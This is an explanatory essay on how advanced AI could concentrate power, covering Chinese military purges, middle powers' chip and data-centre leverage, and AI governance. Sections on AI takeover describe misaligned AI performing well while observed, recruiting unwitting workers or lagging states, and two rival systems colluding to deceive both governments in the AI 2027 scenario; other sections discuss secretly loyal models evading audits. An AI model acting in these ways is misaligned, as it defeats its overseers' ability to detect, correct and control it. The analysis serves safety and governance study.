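China's Communist Party has long worried about losing control of its army. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's century of purges* explains that the party watches officers closely and controls their appointments, so leadership struggles have usually ended inside the party without a military takeover. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The party imprisoned him and used other units for the crackdown, but it still needed thousands of soldiers who would agree to take part.

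In a common account described by Saunders (2026) in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, the Chinese Communist Party gives China's army some freedom in military matters in return for political loyalty. In January 2026, Xi Jinping purged the army's most senior officer, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of its Joint Staff Department, Liu Zhenli. The Lowy Institute's *Purging the generals confirms Xi's absolute power* concludes that Xi's authority over the army is now absolute. The China Leadership Monitor (2026) disagrees, because Xi had to remove generals who had failed to follow his earlier instructions, and has now left important posts empty or filled by less experienced officers.

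Both views could be partly right, since Xi can dismiss any general but still needs somebody to do the general's job. AI could reduce that need. An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force argues that China is increasingly relying on AI to make up for the commanders it has lost, although Chinese military publications insist that people must make the final decisions. The article also warns that political pressure distorts the data these systems use. A leader who replaced frightened officers with AI trained on their reports might get equally bad advice.

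AI could also let a state control civilians with fewer people. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes the present system as corrupt, expensive and dependent on a great deal of human work. The Chinese Communist Party wants a system that needs few people, with AI operating through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. If it succeeds, a future leader facing protests like those of 1989 might not have to rely on soldiers to obey orders to suppress them.

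In China, then, the more likely danger is that one leader or faction would escape the control of the rest of the party. Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies, and several depend on independent courts or legislators from competing parties. But China's leaders have their own reasons to want some of them. Auditing military AI and using more than one supplier would help protect the party from AI that is secretly loyal to a technology executive or a foreign government.

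### If AI systems took power for themselves

A *misaligned* AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. Carl Shulman explained in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, how such systems might gain physical power.

If misaligned AI gained control of the servers it ran on without anyone noticing, it would still depend on data centres that people could find and shut down. Shulman argues that it would therefore have reason to keep behaving well while people built what it needed. They would supply more chips and, with its help, design robots, automate factories and equip their armies. Eventually a largely automated army would disobey an order. Even a country without such an army would be in danger, because AI would be running the factories that could produce one.

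Rivalry would make countries take dangerous steps, such as building robot armies, sooner. If AI and robots set off an industrial explosion, a major power that stayed out would soon be helpless against one that took part. Shulman thinks a country with a lead of one or two years could safely postpone the most dangerous steps. A country with a close rival might decide it could not wait. The American lead is roughly seven months, shorter than the one or two years he had in mind.

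Shulman's personal estimate of the chance of a forcible AI takeover was one in four or one in five, depending on the day. He did not put it higher partly because misaligned systems would have to perform well whenever people could evaluate their work, even if the work was a plan for stopping an AI rebellion. No human conspiracy has had to operate under that constraint. The first highly capable models might also have no hostile goals, in which case researchers could use them to examine later ones.

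### Bargains with countries that are behind

A government might also knowingly help a misaligned AI. Shulman suggests that an AI that had escaped its developers' control could approach a country that was losing the AI race and offer it advanced technology in return for workers, robot factories or data centres that the AI could control. He mentions North Korea, Russia and China as possible partners.

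Patel doubted that any government would be so foolish. Shulman replied that a government might agree for fear that another would accept if it refused, or that the leading powers would overtake it anyway. He compared this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztecs were local people with grievances against the empire, and the Spanish later subjugated these allies too.

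If an AI could gain a state as a partner, countries other than the United States and China may matter too. A country with no leading AI company still has land, electricity and workers, and it can keep foreign inspectors out. Russia's nuclear weapons would also make it very dangerous for anyone else to intervene there. But an AI also needs chips, and the 18% of AI compute outside the two leading countries is spread among many owners. A country that already had large data centres would therefore be a much more useful partner than an isolated one, at least until the isolated country could build or import more computing capacity.

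China might be the most useful partner. It is behind the United States in AI, but it has far more factories and its own chip industry. Trying to keep China permanently behind could make its leaders more willing to accept an offer of partnership, which is one argument for including it in a joint agreement.

### The race ending of AI 2027

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the rival countries' AI systems make an agreement of their own. In the scenario's "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps developing AI despite signs that its models are misaligned. By 2028 its latest system, Agent-5, runs the company's data centres and advises the government, and officials nearly always accept its recommendations.

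In the AI 2027 scenario, the American system Agent-5 and China's best system, DeepCent-2, are both misaligned. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other's interests against people. Agent-5 then warns American generals about new Chinese weapons, while the Chinese systems give Beijing the same warning about American ones. Both countries put AI in charge of special economic zones, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year.

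AI 2027 describes a scenario in which the two governments negotiate an end to the arms race in 2029. They agree to replace their AI systems with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about the welfare of both countries. The existing systems design it together, and international monitors watch as the old models are removed from the chips. But the real compromise is between the two AI systems, and Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both. By 2030 people are in the way of its expanding factories, and it kills almost everyone.

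The scenario is a story with many assumptions, and its dates have not held up well. According to Rodriguez, by September 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for artificial general intelligence to 2029. The story still shows a weakness in joint control. Each government expects its own AI to catch the other side cheating, but this fails if both systems would gain from the same deception. The treaty then makes the problem worse by replacing two rival systems with one. Inspectors could use AI to verify an agreement, but they would need separate evidence that the AI was trustworthy.

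In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain discovers the misalignment and slows down. To protect the company's lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down its American competitors' projects and sell it most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. A small committee of executives and officials ends up in charge. This gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also creates the exclusive access that worries Forethought. Kokotajlo himself calls it a "terrifying path".

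An attempted coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A contributor to *LessWrong*'s discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. Forethought likewise warns that misaligned AI systems might take power from the leaders of a successful coup.

### How long would AI need people?

The most practical objection to these scenarios is that AI needs an enormous amount of human work to keep running. Data centres need electricity, cooling and repairs, and power grids can fail within days if nobody operates them. New chips depend on thousands of suppliers, and even in China, factories have far more human workers than robots. An AI that turned against people too early would soon lose the economy it runs on.

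One reply is that workers may not know whom they are helping. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that superintelligent AI would probably begin by paying millions of people to build things for it. It could guide unskilled workers through each task using their phone cameras. They would have no obvious reason to refuse, especially if the work paid well and seemed to come from an ordinary company.

An AI could also wait until robots had taken over the work. Some people argue that it could even survive the loss of the modern economy. Solar panels and chips can last for decades, and an AI in no hurry could build simpler chip factories that would be too slow to be profitable for any company. But nobody has built a small group of robots that can maintain itself, let alone one that can make chips, so surviving without the modern economy is much more speculative than waiting for robots to take over.

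Shulman accepts that supply chains would give people some protection if AI revealed its intentions early. He thinks they are more valuable before then, because a centralised supply chain gives governments a chance to regulate AI while they still can. AI's dependence on people, like a dictator's, protects them only while they do essential work, and protects them much less if they do not realise that something is wrong.

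### Would more centres be safer?

If two powerful centres of AI are dangerous, it might seem safer to have ten. A simple model shows why the answer is less obvious. Suppose that each centre has a probability of 0.1 of being captured over some period, and that the risks are independent. The figure is only an illustration. For *n* centres:

Chance that at least one falls = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

Chance that all fall = 0.1ⁿ

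The risks might also share a cause, such as a flaw in a model that every centre uses. The lower half of the table assumes a 5% chance that all the centres are captured together. If that doesn't happen, each centre has a separate risk of about 5.3%, which keeps its total risk at 10%.

| | One centre | Two centres | Ten centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: at least one falls | 10% | 19% | 65% |
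| Independent: all fall | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Partly shared: at least one falls | 10% | 15% | 45% |
| Partly shared: all fall | 10% | 5.3% | 5% |

Ten centres would be much more dangerous than two if whoever captured one could then dominate the others. Ten would be far safer if the remaining centres could contain a captured one and the risks of capture were independent. If those risks had a shared cause, having ten centres instead of two would hardly reduce the chance of losing them all.

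Whether capturing one of the two countries would be enough to dominate others depends partly on which one it is. Someone who captured the United States would have most of the world's AI compute, but would still face China's factories and the nuclear weapons of several countries. Someone who captured China would have much less computing power and would probably need longer to dominate other countries. A very fast industrial explosion would make either capture more dangerous, because the other country would have less time to respond.

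The capture of one centre could also make the capture of others more likely. If capturing one of two centres raised the other's risk to 50%, the chance of losing both would rise from 1% to 10%. The second country's risk could rise even without an attack, if it rushed to automate its army in self-defence.

There is good evidence that developers share some of the same risks. Most leading developers depend on TSMC, and some train their models on answers from competitors' models. Kokotajlo estimates that if five companies each ran many copies of a few models, about ten distinct AI "minds" could make most of the important decisions. Even a million copies of one model would provide little independent protection if they all had the same flaw.

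*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests to gain power or take it from others. Models from both countries were slightly more likely to help someone take power from an American target than the reverse. Usage was concentrated, with one model receiving 40% of the requests sent to the 24 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

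Adding centres can also change the risk at each one. Ten centres, each with a 2% risk, would have an 18% chance of losing at least one, about the same as two centres with a 10% risk each. But smaller centres might have weaker security, and closer competition could leave less time for safety. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a world in which two American companies are a month behind the leader. Shulman warned in 2023 that companies this close together would be tempted to take risks because their competitors were. More competitors make it harder for one executive to gain exclusive access, but may make misaligned AI more likely.

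### Will models refuse to help?

Developers can train models to refuse to help someone seize power. Martorell and colleagues found that models refused 23.6% of requests to gain power at another party's expense. The refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models.

The models therefore helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. However, the requests did not specify a method, and people often try to gain power legitimately, for example by winning an election. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the results. Models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, and the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power. This is mildly reassuring about AI takeover,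 although a system with bad intentions might not disclose that it was an AI.

Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with about half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When a request looked routine and only the surrounding material revealed its purpose, all five complied almost every time. Hall used AI to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human judgements.

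Neither study tests what an insider could do. A company's leaders may have access to versions of a model without safeguards, or be able to train the refusals away. Forethought therefore recommends that companies restrict such versions, require several people to approve their use, and keep records that outsiders can review. It also recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone checking the model later can tell whether someone has altered it.

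### Finding secret loyalties

Refusal training does little good if the model is secretly loyal to someone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train open-weight models with secret loyalties that some audits fail to detect. It also describes a leading model in public use that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

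Researchers are developing better tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 models for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and does not disclose it when asked. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who could only question the models did better when they knew whom a model might serve, but still detected few of the loyalties. Auditors can also look for loyalties by examining the training data.

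A loyalty added deliberately may be easier to prevent than one that emerges by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the person adding it needs access to the development process, where access controls and code reviews might stop them and records might reveal what they did. These safeguards help against a rogue employee or a foreign spy, but less against a chief executive who controls the records, so Forethought wants independent auditors to see the training data and the model's inner workings.

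### Dividing control over armed force

Forethought recommends that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to large groups of robots could require approval from several officials, and a court could be given a veto. Separate companies could supply the robots, using AI from different developers. If every company used the same developer's AI to design its robots, a secret loyalty in that AI could still affect all the robots.

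More tentatively, Forethought suggests a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Nobody has tested these measures against an attempted coup. The best evidence for them is indirect and comes from the long history of coups that needed many soldiers to cooperate. An army that needs several approvals may also respond more slowly to an attack, so a government that feared a rival's faster robots would be under pressure to drop the requirement.

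A leader seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, such as contract terms, which a government cannot change without the company's agreement. It adds that many potential dictators would act only if they saw an easy opportunity.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of that example, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead. Hall reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order, but his successor would not have to keep that promise. Congress could require the same protections in every military AI contract, so that the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing suppliers.

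## What other countries can block or bargain for

The United States and China host about 82% of the AI compute delivered since 2022, and American companies run much of the rest. But American chip designers cannot do without machines, processors and memory made by companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These *middle powers*, countries other than the two leaders that have substantial economic or technical strength, could slow advanced AI considerably if they acted together. Most of them also rely on the United States for defence and for access to the best models, so they are better placed to bargain over advanced AI than to block it.

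The table gives rough judgments of what each could threaten.

| Lever | How soon it works | Cost of using it | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop exporting processors or memory | Weeks to months | Some of the country's most valuable exports | Less American military support; Chinese mineral controls |
| Stop selling or servicing chipmaking machines | Months to years | Lost sales, and customers who look for substitutes | American limits on parts; Chinese mineral controls |
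| Switch off data centres | At once | Nearly $200 million a month in revenue per 100 megawatts | No replacement chips or model updates |
| Regulate models or refuse to buy them | Months to years | Later access to some models, or none | Tariffs, or developers staying away |
| Withhold Gulf energy and money | Years | Lost investment returns | Refusal of American chip licences |

### Withholding chips and chipmaking machines

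A chokepoint's power depends on more than market share. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also considers how hard it is to switch suppliers, how long customers take to approve a replacement, how much stock they hold, and how long new factories take to build. By these measures, Taiwan has the most leverage because nearly all advanced AI chips go through its packaging plants.

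If all deliveries of new AI chips stopped for three months, developers would end up with about 21% less computing power than they expected, assuming the world's stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year. Existing models could keep running on the chips developers already had. South Korea has less leverage over the United States because the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory, although Micron could not quickly replace both Korean suppliers.

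Taiwan needs American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts American troops. A long dispute with Washington would put either country's defense at risk, so a threat by either to stop supplying chips would be hard to believe except in a desperate situation.

Withholding Dutch lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, since chip factories would still have their old ones. The loss of spare parts and servicing would probably disrupt production first. Withholding machines may become more effective, however, because each one would matter more if lithography were limiting the growth of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that this growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography.

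### The dispute over ASML

So far, Washington has made more use of ASML's monopoly than the Dutch government has. According to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, American officials persuaded the Dutch prime minister in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to sell EUV machines to China, where the company had not yet shipped one.

The MATCH Act would extend American influence to older equipment. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls on immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines and on support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If allies refused, the United States would impose its own restrictions on their equipment.

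The Dutch government considers the proposed US curbs on ASML's exports unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 26, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the US bill, the MATCH Act. If it passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state media article that cites Reuters. The Dutch parliament has also written to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

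Tech Policy Press's *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* argues that Europe cannot use ASML freely because the market, technology and legal power behind the company are largely American. It treats Dutch lobbying in Washington as a sign that the United States has the leverage.

The Netherlands could also threaten to relax its controls on China. Umair Ghori suggests in Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* that merely making Dutch cooperation conditional would shift leverage. Such a threat would work quickly, and carrying it out might even increase ASML's sales. But Washington could respond by restricting the American parts in ASML's machines, and the Dutch might not want China to make many more AI chips.

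Using ASML against China would cost the company more. Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban* says a ban on DUV exports could cost ASML a quarter of its revenue. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* says the prevailing European view is that the security risks should be balanced against ASML's income and the danger of Chinese retaliation.

### What a country gains by hosting data centres

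In *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy compare countries that host AI data centres to members of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They think even less than 10% of the world's compute could give a country or bloc real leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off.

The comparison probably overstates a host's power while the world's compute is growing quickly. At 2.6-fold growth a year, new chips would replace a 5% loss in about three weeks and an 18% loss in about two and a half months. A sudden shutdown could still badly hurt a company or region that relied on those data centres.

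A host country can use its position without shutting a data centre down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that it can tax the operator, inspect the site, require local partners and keep sensitive data inside the country. But a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would still have a foreign operator, its chips would need replacing every few years, and the models running there would fall behind without updates.

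*Europe 2031* argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of compute. Europe's share of roughly 5% did not protect it in June, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos from everyone. Washington let selected organisations regain access first, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that governments could use such exemptions to reward loyal allies. A country without an exemption might lose the best models for its cyber defence while attackers still had models almost as good.

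Europe's bargaining position will not improve much on current plans. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's AI data centres will grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but that Europe's share of global capacity will rise briefly to 8% before returning to about 5%. Other countries outside the United States and China would reach 11%, helped by large projects in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe could reach 15% with a much more ambitious policy.

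### Where data centres earn the most

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips in ten countries, estimating construction costs, electricity prices, taxes and the time from approval to first operation in each. They then added up twelve years of costs and revenues and the value of the business at the end, discounting later amounts. An American data centre was worth about $10 billion on this measure.

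Delay reduced that value more than any other change in costs or policy they considered:

| Change for an American data centre | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year later | $550 million |
| Doubling the electricity price | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

The United Arab Emirates ranks first because projects there take about 22 months to start running. The United States ranks second at 24 months, while projects take about 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These rankings could change quickly. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If Indian projects took a year less, India would rise from fifth to second.

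The model estimates returns, not where companies will build, and its construction times outside the United States are uncertain. It also assumes the same revenue in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that cloud companies charged 23% more for older Nvidia chips in South Korea, and in their model 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by 8.5%. If the Korean premium lasted, it would add several times more value than the country's slow construction removes. A government with strong local demand may therefore have more to offer than its ranking suggests.

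### Energy and capital from the Gulf

The Emirates' advantage comes partly from the government's ability to make state-owned utilities put AI projects first. But the Gulf countries together produced just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of American production. AI data centres worldwide may need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030, so the Gulf could host an important part of the industry but hardly most of it.

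War has made the region less attractive. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. By one estimate, war insurance costs $5 million for $100 million of cover, nineteen times the earlier level. In the model, if the conflict delayed projects by six months and raised costs modestly, returns in the Emirates would be 1.7% below those in the United States. With a year's delay and higher costs, the Emirates would fall to sixth place.

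The largest American companies, which will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, could also replace Gulf money. It matters more to countries without such companies. France, for example, is pursuing a data centre venture worth over $30 billion with the Emirates. If a Gulf state withheld its money or land, the effect would be felt only as future projects fell through, whereas Washington could refuse a chip licence straight away.

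### Carnegie's coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead a loose network of democracies that would build and govern advanced AI together. Members would speed up security reviews of one another's investments, work together on minerals and safety research, and agree on common rules for testing models. They might also negotiate preferential access to chips.

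At home, each government would concentrate on getting data centres connected sooner. Industry insiders told the Carnegie researchers that developers drop two-thirds of their requests for grid connections when they have to pay to stay in the queue. If data centres cut their use of grid power 1% of the time, the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres.

The case for American participation is that the US grid is short of capacity, local opposition to data centres is growing, and many foreign customers want computing in their own countries. Allies could supply sites, electricity and money, with less risk than the Gulf. The Trump administration has already started Pax Silica, an alliance of countries in the AI supply chain, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think its rhetoric suggests that its plans for data centres focus largely on the Gulf.

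The stated aim of Europe 2031 is to shift the balance toward democracies without speeding up AI overall. That is possible while chips are scarce. The paper notes that chipmakers are already working close to full capacity, so a new data centre in France would mostly take chips that would have gone elsewhere. If power became the main limit instead, faster permits would speed up the whole industry.

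A larger democratic lead could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues hope, but it could also make China less willing to accept limits that preserved the lead. The main weakness for the allies is their dependence on Washington, so they would need a promise of continued access to models as well as chips.

### What national rules can reach

A government without a leading AI company can still set conditions for selling or using AI in its country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how far 19 countries and the European Union had done so by the end of July. It covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and records provisions on assessing risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents.

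Of the 382 provisions found, only 85, or 22%, were in binding law. The European Union had 26 of these and Brazil 18. Ten countries had no binding provision of their own, although EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties that applied to the developers of general-purpose models.

The EU and South Korea define dangerous models differently. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and covers only models that are also state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore face strict rules in the EU but not in South Korea.

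Most prohibitions apply too late to stop a dangerous model from being developed. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. Regulators can test capabilities before release but can punish misuse only after it happens. More than half of the prohibitions specify no way to detect a violation.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments could close this gap without waiting for an international treaty. Giving an existing institute legal powers would be quicker than creating a new one, though it would not make a foreign developer stay in the market.

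Many countries rely on older regulators instead. A bank supervisor can pressure banks quickly because it already licenses them. But its reporting rules may cover only fraud, data breaches and service failures, so a dangerous AI incident that involved none of these might go unreported.

Government purchasing can also work quickly. A 2026 Japanese guideline requires companies selling generative AI to the government to show that they have tested it and to check it again after a major update. If several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would have a good reason to provide it everywhere.

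Researchers disagree about how much such rules change the models themselves. Some cited by Schwab and colleagues expect developers to sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra paperwork for Europe. Others reply that the EU's code of practice covers safety measures inside the model, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation, thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI because they cannot realistically constrain American developers. Most of the rules in the study already focus on use.

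The study covers written civilian rules and does not measure their enforcement. It also takes many of its categories from EU law, which helps the EU look thorough. But the shortage of binding duties on developers is too large for the choice of categories to explain.

### Davidson's two-stage plan

Tom Davidson, who argued that a country leading in AI might outgrow the rest of the world, proposed a plan in 2026 for countries that could be left behind. The plan is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and members of the EU.

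In the first stage, these countries would help the United States compete with China by supplying chips and giving diplomatic and military support. In return, their companies would get frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to the American military's. If Washington refused, they would have to be willing to turn to China for AI instead.

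Davidson thinks access alone might let these countries stay prosperous and fairly powerful, because most of the factories, skilled workers and established businesses that make AI useful are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, they may capture only a small part of the gains. He does not recommend that middle powers try to build their own frontier models, because catching up would be very hard.

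The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of this stage. Taiwan could hardly make such a threat, and Japan and South Korea would risk losing their main military ally. European countries have more freedom to make it, but Chinese models are still several months behind American ones. The bargain could also weaken the partners' position, since the United States would need them less once it had beaten China.

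In the second stage, if the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance, the other countries would first ask it to slow down. They would also ask it to build superintelligent AI that refused to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become much richer than everyone else. Davidson suggests that a government with no wish to conquer anyone would give up little, and would gain cooperation from countries that might otherwise threaten its data centres or even threaten nuclear war.

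Davidson also sees serious problems with this idea. The promise would be binding only if the US government could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one, or destroy its data centres. The government would have to hand over military and political power permanently, which he admits might seem insane to Americans.

Other countries could not verify the promise just by inspecting how the company trained the AI. They would also have to know whether any combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. He expects control to pass gradually, with no clear moment when people lose the ability to take it back.

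That transfer could protect smaller countries from an American government but leave everyone exposed to a misaligned AI, because nobody could correct the system if training had failed. A more modest request would avoid this danger. Davidson wants countries to start asking now to see the rules that govern powerful AI in the US government, and to argue that military AI should obey international law. They have more leverage today than they will after the United States pulls further ahead. Davidson, who lives in Britain, acknowledges his bias and says a world with more independent powers also has drawbacks.

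### Who should have a say?

There are reasons to include other countries besides their bargaining power. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments control it. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), he argues that billions of people depend on decisions made elsewhere about safety, values and which languages models support. He also cites a study of over 10,000 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, which found that three-quarters had American or Chinese employers.

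The argument is strongest for risks that cross borders. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, people in Nigeria would be in danger even if no Nigerian company had used it. They may also get fewer of the benefits. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) warns that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as industrialisation did in the nineteenth century.

Including more governments in decisions about advanced AI would not necessarily give their citizens a say. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Such an assembly could make decisions more legitimate, but governments would still have to enforce them.

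The practical objection is that more parties make agreement harder. If each government had an independent 90% chance of accepting a treaty, two would both accept it 81% of the time, but twenty would all accept it only 12% of the time. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to the risk of losing control of AI, including emergency switches in New South Wales and human approval in India. They also cite Chatham House researchers, who doubt that meaningful global coordination is possible before a cross-border AI crisis.

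Other countries could have a say without each having a veto. Washington and Beijing could negotiate the first limits while consulting the countries that host data centres or make chips, then invite others to join. Consultation would have to come early to give other countries much influence, since the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contemplates barring non-members from renting AI chips or using models over the internet. The two governments would have reason to listen, because they would need access to data centres in other countries to check that the limits were being followed there.
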